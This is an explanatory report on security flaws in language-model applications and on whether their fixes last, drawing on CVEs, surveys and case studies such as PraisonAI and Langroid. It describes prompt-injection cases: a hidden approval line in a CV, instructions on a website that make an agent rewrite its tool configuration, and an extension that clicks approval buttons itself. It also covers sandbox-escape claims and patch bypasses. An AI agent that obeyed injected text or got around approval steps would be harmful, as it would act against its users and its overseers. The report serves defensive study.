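# Durability of fixes for vulnerabilities in applications built on language models

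## How language-model applications work and where their vulnerabilities arise

A large language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. On its own it produces only text. An application surrounds the model with ordinary software that assembles the model's input and acts on its output. For example, a chatbot displays the model's reply on a web page, a coding assistant runs the commands the model writes, and an email assistant sends the message it drafts. Attackers can exploit both mistakes in the ordinary software and the trust that the software places in the model. Some fixes for these flaws last much longer than others, and the difference depends a good deal on where in the application the flaw is.

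*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, divides the software around language models into three layers. The data layer prepares and stores documents, the model layer trains and runs the models, and the application layer connects the models to users and tools. The application layer contained 50.3% of the vulnerabilities, and the model layer contained 42.7%.

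### A question about a table

Langroid, an open-source Python framework for language-model applications, includes a component called TableChatAgent that answers questions about a table. The developer supplies the table as a file, a web address or a data object from pandas, the usual Python library for tabular data.

The application begins by assembling a prompt. Langroid's code summarises the table by listing its column names, statistics for the numeric columns and, for text columns with fewer than ten distinct values, the values themselves. It pastes this summary into the system message, the opening part of the prompt, where developers put their own instructions. The user's question follows. Many applications also search a store of files for passages close in meaning to the question and copy the best matches, called retrieved documents, into the prompt. Here, a retrieved document might be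 a page explaining what each column measures. Everything the model receives in this way is its context.

The model then replies with a line of code. LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration*, the documentation for a similar component in another framework, gives an example using the Titanic's passenger list. When the user asked how many people had more than three siblings, the model wrote a short expression to select and count the matching rows. It issued the expression as a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software ran the expression in a Python interpreter and added the result, 30, to the context, and the model turned it into a sentence for the user.

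A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source reaches a component with more power. The question, the table and any retrieved page crossed one when they entered the context, and the model's expression crossed another when it reached the interpreter. The interpreter is a sink, the place where harm occurs. Sinks in other applications include a database that runs a query, a browser that displays a page, and a web request that can carry private data out.

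A later exchange in the same documentation shows some of what this sink will accept. The user asked for the square root of the passengers' average age. The model's first attempt failed because the interpreter had not loaded Python's mathematics library. The model then wrote an instruction to load it, the interpreter ran it, and the next attempt returned 5.45. This did no harm, but the task needed only arithmetic on a table, and the interpreter loaded a library because the model's output instructed it to. Python also has libraries that delete files and open network connections. LangChain warns on the same page that the component executes Python written by the model and that this can do damage.

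A component of Langroid had a code-injection flaw in versions before 0.53.15, according to *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The component evaluated expressions with a pandas function, so untrusted users who could reach it, such as visitors to a public website, could run code on the server.

### Prompt injection

To reach that interpreter, the stranger has to get the model to write the code. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it sits in material the model reads, such as an email or web page. The victim of an indirect injection is often the person using the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in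 December 2025, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. Without any access to the software, a candidate can hide a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

The table application can also be attacked indirectly. Langroid's summary copies some cell values into the system message, so an outsider can use a spreadsheet to insert text among the developer's instructions.

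Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

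Developers label each part of a prompt with special markers that identify it as a system message, a user's message or the output of a tool. Training teaches the model to rank these sources, so that it should treat a tool's output as information and never as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

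*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on why the labels fail. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then applied them to a conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct labels, the classifiers gave the passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being its own reasoning. The average was still 85% after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label.

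Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment supports a causal link. When the researchers reworded one family of attack texts so that they kept their argument but no longer sounded like the role they imitated, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

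*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a model that kept instructions and data apart would still not be entirely safe, because hostile data can reach the arguments of a tool call even when the model ignores every instruction in that data. For example, if an attacker changes a colleague's address in a document, an assistant that looks up the address there will send the email to the wrong place without following any instruction from the attacker.

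The damage a successful prompt injection can do depends on what the application lets the model do. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. That worst case has grown as developers build agents, applications in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Security researcher Ariel Fogel made the same point at a conference in June 2026, saying that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now start a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

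### From a report to a public record

Someone who finds a flaw usually prepares a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works on a real copy of the software. The recommended next steps are fairly settled, at least for open-source projects. *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*, a guide from GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, describes a process in which the reporter first notifies the maintainers privately. The maintainers develop and test a patch in a private draft advisory, request a CVE identifier, and then publish the advisory, a notice of the vulnerability that usually lists the affected and fixed versions. If a project offers no private channel, the reporter may have to open a public issue to make contact, and GitHub advises leaving out all information about the bug.

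A CVE is an identifier in the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign these identifiers so that people can be confident they are discussing the same flaw. Those organisations include GitHub and huntr, a platform that pays for reports of bugs in AI software. According to the CVE Program's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), huntr reserved an identifier for a flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, on 24 December 2024 and published the record 86 days later, on 20 March 2025. A CVE entry does not certify that the patch works.

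### Flaws that need the model and flaws that do not

Most vulnerability entries for language-model software describe bugs that could have occurred in any program. To separate these from flaws that depend on a model, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part. A flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with models, does not meet this definition because an attacker could write files to the server through ordinary requests to the application. Neither does a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where a malicious model file runs code while the library is loading it, before the model has generated anything.

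Ma and colleagues built their dataset, LiLCVE, by searching three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr. The same flaw often appears in more than one database, so the 3,790 entries they retrieved contained 2,888 distinct records. Five security researchers labelled each record independently, tracing the attacker's input through the application to the sink, and settled disagreements by discussion. They excluded 2,772 records as unrelated to language models and kept 116. An attacker needs the model to exploit 41 of these. The other 75, which the paper calls LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, are flaws in software integrated with language models that an attacker can exploit without involving the model.

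LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities make up 1.4% of the records collected, or 35% of those kept. Neither figure is a good estimate for language-model applications in general, because Huntr's list includes general machine-learning and computing frameworks, which inflate the number of records collected, and the researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41. Still, it is clear enough that these vulnerabilities are a minority. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities from the same field, Ma and colleagues count only 11 whose exploitation requires a model. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that the most common root cause, at 45.7%, was poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections. A statistic about "vulnerabilities in LLM software" therefore mostly measures ordinary bugs unless its compilers have filtered them out.

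Ma and colleagues sort the 41 by what the model contributes to the attack:

| Category | Records | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expression execution | 20 | Code that the application runs |
| Generated query execution | 7 | A query that a database runs |
| Agent or tool action | 7 | The choice of a tool, or the arguments for it |
| Model output rendering | 4 | Content that a page displays |
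| Model output parsing or dispatch | 3 | Structured output that other software interprets |

They rate 21 of the 41 flaws (51.2%) as critical, the highest severity band. The sample is small, but a high share is unsurprising because in nearly half of the cases the application runs code the model wrote.

An early example of generated code, from April 2023, is a LangChain component that solved mathematical problems by having the model write Python. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) describes how prompt injection could make the component execute arbitrary code. The table application works on the same principle. The LlamaIndex flaw involved generated queries. NVD's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) describes prompt injection that led to SQL injection, through which an attacker could create files or make the service unavailable.

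Vulnerabilities can arise when a model calls tools. OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one in mcp-markdownify-server, a program that gives models tools for converting documents. One tool read files and returned their contents, and a crafted prompt could make the model use it to read any file on the machine. The model only had to call a legitimate tool with the name of a file it should not have read, without anyone generating code.

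An application that checks user input can still be vulnerable if it does not adequately check the model's output. The chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT checked what users typed, but according to NVD's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024) it did not adequately check what the model returned, so a script in the model's output could run in other users' browsers.

The parsing example is a flaw in vLLM, software for running models on servers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) traces the flaw to a parser that interpreted the arguments of tool calls with eval, a Python function that executes any expression it receives. A logged-in user who got the model to pass code as an argument could run that code on the server. Using eval on untrusted text is an old programming mistake, and the flaw counts as LLM-in-the-loop only because the text passes through a model first. A developer could fix it by replacing eval with a parser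 that reads values without executing them, regardless of what the model writes.

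## How developers respond to a reported vulnerability

A developer who receives a vulnerability report can patch the code, change a service it hosts, put the risky feature behind an opt-in setting, remove the feature, document the risk, call the behaviour intended, or not answer. The last three leave the software unchanged, so users and operators (the people who install and run it) have to avoid the danger themselves.

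### The range of responses

Patching is the most familiar response. LlamaIndex, like Langroid, has a component that answers questions about a table by running Python the model writes. After a report that a crafted question could make the component run an attacker's code, the developers released a patch that rejected code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names. Wang and colleagues note that a later report described code that did the same damage without those patterns. A patch to installed software also protects only the people who install the patch.

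A company that hosts an application can fix it for every user at once by changing its own servers. The web interface of Letta AI, a hosted platform for building agents, offered logged-in users only remote connections to tools, but Letta's servers also accepted requests to start a program locally. Researchers at the security company OX Security altered a request and ran commands on Letta's production servers, as they describe in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. Letta could close this path by rejecting such requests on the server. OX Security gives no date for a fix.

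An opt-in setting keeps the feature but turns it off by default. The LangChain component in the Titanic example won't start unless the developer sets a parameter that allows dangerous code. This protects developers who would otherwise have enabled code execution without noticing, but a developer who sets the parameter is as exposed as before.

Anthropic chose to remove Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude Desktop agent, which runs commands on the user's computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension able to control the claude.ai website could send commands through Dispatch as though they came from the user, even to a different computer signed in to the same account. Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October, which left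 users exposed for more than five months. According to Weizman, the same attack works through two other features that let the web control a local agent, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions.

*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, describes how the maintainers of vLLM responded to CVE-2025-30165 by documenting in detail why it needed no patch. They explained that an attacker could trigger the vulnerability only in an uncommon deployment pattern or in a retired version that vLLM no longer used by default. The explanation helps operators who read it and can tell which version they are running.

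The security company Armadin described a chain of attacks on Claude Cowork for Windows, which runs the agent's commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. The chain gave an attacker full privileges inside the sandbox and removed its network restrictions. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), Anthropic denied that this was a security issue and replied that the attacker must already be able to run code on the host machine.

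Sometimes the reporter hears nothing for weeks. OX Security reported a flaw to the maintainers of LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, on 11 January 2026. Although OX Security contacted them repeatedly, they did not acknowledge the report until 18 March, 66 days later. A report about data leaks in the chatbot Grok also stayed open for months.

### How many flaws get a fix

Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities in their survey (56.7%), although 8% of those fixes proved ineffective. Developers did not necessarily refuse to fix the other 229, because the survey covers reports from January 2023 to October 2024 and they had had little time to deal with the most recent ones.

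*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reports a higher figure for a single project, OpenClaw, which is an agent that people run on their own machines as a personal assistant. The researchers examined 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern. The maintainers had closed 137 of these, or 76%. However, maintainers can close an issue without changing any code, and the researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit each reported weakness. The 76% is therefore better read as the share of reports the maintainers had dealt with than as the share they had fixed.

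Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also studied timing, using 50 advisories published on GitHub up to June 2025. Twenty-one concerned applications that depend on a language model for their main function, such as Open WebUI. The other 29 concerned inference frameworks such as vLLM, which run models on local hardware.

| Estimated time to fix | Applications | Inference frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 41 days | 398.5 days |
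| Mean | 234 days | 504 days |
| Longest | 819 days | 2,340 days |
| Fixes with an assumed starting date | 5 of 17 | 14 of 29 |

These figures measure how long users were exposed, from the release of the vulnerable version to the release of the fixed one, not how quickly developers replied. Suppose a developer releases a flawed version on 1 January, receives a report of the flaw on 1 December, and releases a fix two days later. The figure would be 336 days. The researchers chose this interval because projects publish advisories only after the patch, so the advisory's date does not show when the exposure began.

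The estimates are also rough. When an advisory described the affected versions only as those before the fix, the researchers assumed the flaw dated from the project's first public release. They did this for nearly half of the framework fixes, so part of the gap between the two medians may come from advisories that do not show when a flaw appeared. The longest exposure, 2,340 days, must be from Amazon's SageMaker library, because the other two frameworks in the study, vLLM and llama.cpp, date only from 2023.

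Gomez-Rangel and colleagues compare their means with an average patch delay of about 40 days in ordinary open-source projects on GitHub. They also cite roughly two years for Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, and seven years for the encryption library OpenSSL. Figures this far apart probably measure different intervals, so they do not establish that developers of language-model software are slower than others.

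The study does not show how long an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability takes to fix. The most common flaws in the applications it examined were ordinary web bugs. Six advisories described ways an attacker could make the server send requests of their choosing, and five described scripts an attacker could store in a page. The researchers classify three vulnerabilities as specific to language models because they affected the model or its data, but all three came from ordinary access-control failures.

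Four of the 50 vulnerabilities had no patch, and all four were rated high or critical. One is the vLLM flaw whose maintainers thought a patch unnecessary. The others are an SQL injection, an exposure of sensitive data and a denial-of-service flaw. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues think fixing these three would require substantial changes to how the applications build queries, check permissions and handle requests. They say maintainers may have fixed some of the four without announcing it. However, one of the paper's tables lists the data exposure as patched.

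### From report to fix, and from fix to installation

Measuring how quickly developers fix a vulnerability requires the date it was reported. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used such dates for software in general. Part of its evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of the programme's advisories, the median wait for a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians exclude reports that never led to a fix. Chrome was faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for vulnerabilities reported by outsiders.

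The pace held even as the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The latest quarter of the Zero Day Initiative's data may show signs of strain, as the median reached 148 days, but that figure comes from 28 cases over six weeks.

The share of reports that lead to a fix varies much more. Programmes that sent selected reports to outside maintainers had 58 to 94% of them fixed, compared with 5 to 26% for reports sent in bulk. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, had 82 of its 87 reports fixed, while maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent them directly. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also examine different software and that their reports differ in validity, severity and age, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole difference.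 Still, maintainers of a small open-source project who receive hundreds of machine-generated reports are unlikely to fix them as quickly as Chrome's developers fix theirs.

Publishing a fix does not remove the flaw from copies already in use. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They also cite older research in which a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Automatic updates help, though perhaps less than expected. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, updates installed silently reached half of them in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

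Meanwhile, the patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which AI models wrote working browser attacks from public patches within hours. These figures cover software in general, and comparable ones for language-model applications are lacking. Operators of a self-hosted chatbot or agent face the same delay in installing updates, but users of a hosted service do not have to install the server's fix.

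### Which prompt injections qualify for a reward

Vendors' reporting rules influence which flaws researchers look for. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 alongside its existing programme for security vulnerabilities. The new programme accepts reports of serious abuse or safety risks even if those risks do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability, and staff can move reports between the two programmes.

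OpenAI's public programme covers third-party prompt injection if an attacker's text can take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its content rules, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show that the harm is plausible and material.

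The 50% threshold makes reports easier to verify, since a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. But an attack that succeeds far less often can still be dangerous. An injected email that works one time in five would not qualify, yet if an attacker sent it to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail, it could take over about 200 of those assistants.

To qualify for a reward, an issue must also be fixable through a clear set of steps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, and OpenAI says that it cannot reward requests for general product improvements. A flaw with a definite location, such as a tool that sends data to any web address, fits this rule much more easily than prompt injection itself, which David C argues may have no complete remedy. The rule may therefore encourage researchers to report, and OpenAI to fix, one attack route at a time,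 although OpenAI can still fix flaws that earn no reward.

Anthropic's decisions on the two Claude reports suggest a different test, based on what access the attacker must already have. It accepted the Dispatch report, in which a browser extension became able to run commands on a computer, and rejected the Cowork report, in which the attacker could already run them. Two cases cannot establish a general policy, but the distinction is reasonable, and it is central to a larger dispute over the Model Context Protocol.

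### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the part of an application that uses them is a client. In one arrangement, called stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly.

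The client starts that program with a command, which it usually reads from a configuration file. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs) for building on MCP run whatever command the configuration names. If the command does not start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run commands on the machine.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) calls this a critical vulnerability in the protocol. It reports more than 30 disclosures to affected projects and lists ten affected products, of which three had patches, six were marked only as reported, and one had issued a warning. The 150 million in the title is a count of software downloads, many of which may never expose the configuration to a stranger, and the 200,000 servers are an upper estimate.

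Most of these attacks do not involve a model. In many of the listed products, the attacker enters a command through a web interface. Of the ten attacks, only the one on Windsurf, an AI code editor, depends on prompt injection, so only that one is clearly an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the developers' answers, which were broadly similar. Anthropic said that running the command was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". The developers of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP software, also called the behaviour intended. LangChain said that application authors must validate and sanitise untrusted input. The makers of Cursor, another AI code editor, pointed out that a user must accept any edit to the configuration file. Google conceded more than the others, calling the behaviour in its Gemini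 CLI tool a known issue with no fix planned in the near term.

### The "intended behaviour" argument

The argument for leaving the SDKs unchanged is that the user granted the power to run commands, the documentation discloses the risk, and the operator is responsible for isolating the system. If all three are true, an attacker who exploits the feature is taking advantage of a setup mistake, and the SDK has no flaw to fix.

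*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) compares MCP configuration with ordinary programming tools. When a developer copies a project from the internet and opens it in the editor VS Code, six kinds of configuration file may be able to run commands on the machine. Programmers accept this because setting up a project often means running commands. By the same reasoning, a function whose purpose is to start a program must accept the name of a program. Someone who can already run commands gains no new power by entering one into an MCP configuration, so doing this crosses no trust boundary.

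Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies similar reasoning to a client and server connected by stdio. A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. The policy therefore excludes reports of flaws that only let one crash or block the other. It accepts reports of sandbox escapes and flaws that an attacker can reach through a remote connection.

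This reasoning is sound when the developer writes the command into the application's own code. It also supports Anthropic's decision on Claude Cowork, since an attacker who can run code on the host may not need to escape a sandbox to reach the user's files. But in many of OX Security's cases, the attacker is a third party who supplies the command, which the application then passes on.

Users do not always seem to have granted the power that an attacker can use. LangFlow gives a session token to anyone who opens its interface, without a login, and the token is enough to submit an MCP configuration. OX Security found 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet. Their operators had chosen to run LangFlow, but they do not seem to have agreed to let strangers run commands. Letta's interface did not offer the local option that the researchers used.

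Windsurf is a harder case because its users want an agent that edits files. In OX Security's demonstration, the victim visited a malicious website and copied a prompt from it. Windsurf then fetched the site, received hidden instructions, and changed its MCP configuration without first showing the user the change. The new command ran immediately. Permission to edit files is weak evidence of consent to a command that the user never saw. Cursor's approval step gives its developers a better claim that the user consented, provided that the user can see and understand the command. However, the user may not be the one who clicks. In Weizman's attack on Dispatch, the extension pressed the "Allow" buttons itself.

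Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that attackers may be able to execute any command with the client's privileges and that users may be unable to see which commands run. The guide requires clients that offer one-click setup of a local server to show the exact command in full, identify it as dangerous and obtain explicit approval.

However, the guide is written for developers, operators and security professionals. Someone using an application built on MCP may not know that it uses the protocol. The guide's current text also doesn't prove what developers knew when they built the affected products, because it describes a version of MCP released in July 2026, after OX Security's report. OX Security also objects that nothing in the SDK warns developers when they pass in a command. It proposed a setting, off by default, that developers would have to turn on before running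 arbitrary commands, much like LangChain's.

The guide requires consent for one-click setup but only recommends a sandbox. It warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, so an operator who follows the default has no isolation. The security policy states that the stdio connection is not a sandbox, and it makes operators responsible for enforcing isolation if they run servers with reduced privileges.

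Many operators do not create that isolation. Wang and colleagues observe that many frameworks assume a secure local environment, but a significant number of users put them on open networks without adequate access controls. Akhond and colleagues analysed a post in which an OpenClaw user described an exposed gateway, disabled sandboxing and credentials stored in plain text. A skilled operator could avoid all of this, but one who does not know that a connection setting can start a program has little reason to set up isolation.

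These cases support Anthropic's position on the SDK function more than they support the applications that expose it to strangers. The applications have a flaw whether or not the SDK does, and their developers can fix it without waiting for Anthropic. But fixing applications one by one doesn't prevent the next developer from making the same mistake.

OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs so that every project would inherit the protection, and suggested a list of permitted commands as one option. But in its own tests, researchers got around such a list in Flowise, a tool for building language-model applications, by using a permitted command to run another. The opt-in setting would not stop an attacker once a developer had enabled it, but it would alert the person writing the code to the danger. Requiring that step seems a small burden given how many applications depend on the library.

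According to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved security enforcement from the protocol to the developers and systems that use it, and a new deprecation policy keeps those changes in place until at least mid-2027.

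## What counts as a lasting fix and what counts as a bypass

The simplest way to check a patch is to repeat the reported attack. This tests only the original trigger, meaning the exact input and code path shown in the report. Patches sometimes fail even this test. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, describes an Internet Explorer flaw that attackers were exploiting in September 2019. A demonstration of the attack still worked after Microsoft's patch, and the company had to release another patch in November. A patch that passes can still leave users exposed, because an attacker may be able to change the input or reach the same operation by another route.

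A better test starts from the invariant, the security property that the fix should guarantee on every path. For a tool that reads files, the invariant might be that it never reads outside a particular folder. A bypass is a way to violate the same invariant after the fix. An incomplete fix blocks the original trigger but still allows the invariant to be violated in other ways. Durability is how long, and under how much testing, the invariant holds after the fix.

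In the review for Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, Stone applies a similar standard to software in general. Under this standard, a patch is correct if it ends all exploitation of the vulnerability, comprehensive if it covers every place that needs it, and complete only if it is both. Stone observes that vendors often block only the path used in a demonstration.

Whether a fix counts as lasting depends on how broadly the invariant is stated. For Langroid's table application, a reasonable invariant is that text from an untrusted person can't make the interpreter do anything except calculate on the table. If the invariant were only that the interpreter rejects the code in the report, almost any patch would last, and if it were that nobody can ever run their own code on the server, an unrelated bug in the web server would count as a bypass. It is safest to take the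 invariant from the original advisory before looking at what happened later, since otherwise one can choose the wording that gives the preferred answer.

A model's output varies between runs, which complicates such tests. A prompt injection that works one time in five would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, even with no fix. A tester who replays an attack through a model therefore needs many attempts to judge whether the patch works. Testing the sink directly avoids this problem, but it does not measure how often the model would produce the dangerous output.

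### Bypasses, regressions and new flaws

After a fix, a project may receive another report that looks much like the last one. The remedy depends on the kind of failure the report describes, and some of these reports are not evidence that the fix failed.

An attacker may follow the original path with changed input if the developers have put a check in the right place but it lets some harmful input through. Stone (2022) gives an example from Apple's iOS, where a patch for a memory error checked that a size was below a maximum but did not check a minimum. LlamaIndex's patch, which rejected certain code patterns, had the same kind of weakness.

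A sibling path is a second code path to the same kind of sink. The check may work, but the second path doesn't pass through it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 defective security fixes in the Linux kernel. In one, developers corrected a flaw in several file systems but missed it in tmpfs. Agent frameworks are prone to this problem because they often provide several ways to load a tool, read a file or evaluate an expression.

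Changed input isn't always easy to distinguish from a sibling path. Stone compares two Windows flaws that differ mainly in a number identifying the type of message sent to a printing component. The attacker changes only the input, but that change selects a different branch of the code.

In a regression, a fix works until a later change to the software undoes it. Developers fixed a bug in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in 2013, but a later change removed the protection in 2016. Stone reports that attackers were exploiting the bug in 2022. This counts as a bypass because the exploit violates the original invariant, though the fix held for about three years. Developers can catch regressions by rerunning old attacks on each new release, but this test would not find a sibling path.

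A fix can also introduce a new flaw. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a Linux bug that let an invalid device name crash the system. The first patch added a check on names but misread the check's result, so the system rejected most valid names as well. This new denial of service was a serious defect, but it was not a bypass because it did not bring back crashes caused by invalid names. A study of fixes should count such cases separately.

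Finally, a new vulnerability report may be unrelated to the old fix. Before version 0.64.0, Langroid's file tools could read and write outside their assigned folder. An earlier patch to Langroid's table component was not meant to protect those tools, so this flaw is not evidence of how well that patch lasted. Someone who only counted vulnerabilities by project could mistake it for a repeat failure.

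### A sibling path in PraisonAI

PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents, is a well-documented example of a sibling path. At start-up, it automatically loaded tools from a file called tools.py in the folder where it ran. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026), anyone who could place a malicious file there, for example through a shared project, could run code on the machine. The developers added a setting, off by default, that an operator had to turn on before PraisonAI would load local tools. The invariant was that tools.py must not run unless the operator had opted in.

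The developers added this check to two source files but missed a third, which also loaded tools whenever PraisonAI ran a recipe, a template that could come from a local folder or a GitHub repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) describes how an attacker could reach this path with a web request that needed no login by default. Neither attack requires a language model, so both exploit ordinary software flaws in a language-model framework.

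*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) uses the case to show that a patch can block a replay of the original attack and still fail a test of the invariant. One probe repeated the original trigger, and the other tried to load a tool through the recipe code. Garware found this second path by reading the source code, which is a better way to find sibling paths than making small changes to the original attack.

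Both probes planted a harmless file that left a marker if PraisonAI ran it. A missing marker could mean that the patch had worked or that the test was broken. For example, if the test installation lacked a component, PraisonAI might fail to load any tool and appear secure. Each probe therefore had a positive control, a permitted action that had to succeed. Garware turned on the opt-in setting and checked that the same path now ran the planted file.

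Each test had three possible verdicts:

- If the control failed, the result was inconclusive.
- If the control succeeded and the forbidden action also succeeded, the result was a violation.
- If the control succeeded and the forbidden action had no effect, the result was "no violation observed".

With the opt-in setting off, Garware obtained these results:

| PraisonAI version | Original trigger | Recipe path |
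|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

The advisory lists 4.5.139 as the fixed version, but Garware found that the check first appeared in 4.5.140. The most important row is 4.6.31, where a developer who replayed the original attack would have concluded that the patch worked, even though the recipe path still ran planted code. That path received its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334, and an advisory whose title describes it as a bypass of the earlier patch.

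Garware also checked the test in fourteen trial runs, twelve of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a failed control, a missing function or a marker left over from an earlier run. All fourteen gave the expected verdict. The test avoided counting old markers by writing a new random token each time and accepting only markers that contained it. However, if the control fails for an unrelated reason, the test gives an inconclusive result even when the forbidden action has clearly succeeded.

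The verdict "no violation observed" in the bottom row of the table is accurate for version 4.6.32, but it covers only the two paths that Garware tried. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes two more places, in a fourth source file, that violated the invariant by loading code without the check until version 4.6.40. Garware mentions this file and calls the flaw unfixed, but both OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) list 4.6.40 as the fixed version. The GitLab entry also lists an earlier fix in 4.5.128, which makes four successive fixes for the way PraisonAI loads code.

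The study demonstrates a difference between the original trigger and a sibling path in only one case. Garware chose the cases by hand, partly because they could be tested offline, and does not estimate how common incomplete fixes are. In five other cases, from the frameworks Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, Garware compared versions before and after a fix but did not test a separate path. The PraisonAI probes called the loading functions directly and did not carry out the full attack over the web. Garware ran all the tests, and nobody has independently repeated them. Still, the public advisory supports the central finding by identifying the same missed file and fixed version.

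### The Langroid sequence

Langroid's table component, which has LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, is a harder case. The first advisory, CVE-2025-46724, appeared on 20 May 2025. Langroid responded in version 0.53.15 by sanitising the model's expressions by default. NVD describes this as a way to tackle "the most common attack vectors", which is less than a complete fix.

Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag* explains that the filter permits a list of approved table operations, limits how deeply an expression can nest them, and blocks any variable except the table. A developer who needs more can turn the filter off with the full_eval setting. The documentation warns that this "removes all protection" and should be used only when all input comes from trusted sources.

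On 4 February 2026, 260 days after the first advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported a way through the filter in its default mode. When one of the filter's checks found an invalid value, it returned "false" but did not stop the expression. The filter also allowed access to some of Python's internal attributes. An attacker could combine approved operations to get from the table to a function that runs any code. This is a bypass by changed input, because the path, the sink and the invariant were the same as before. OSV also calls it a bypass of the earlier fix. Version 0.59.32 closed the bypass.

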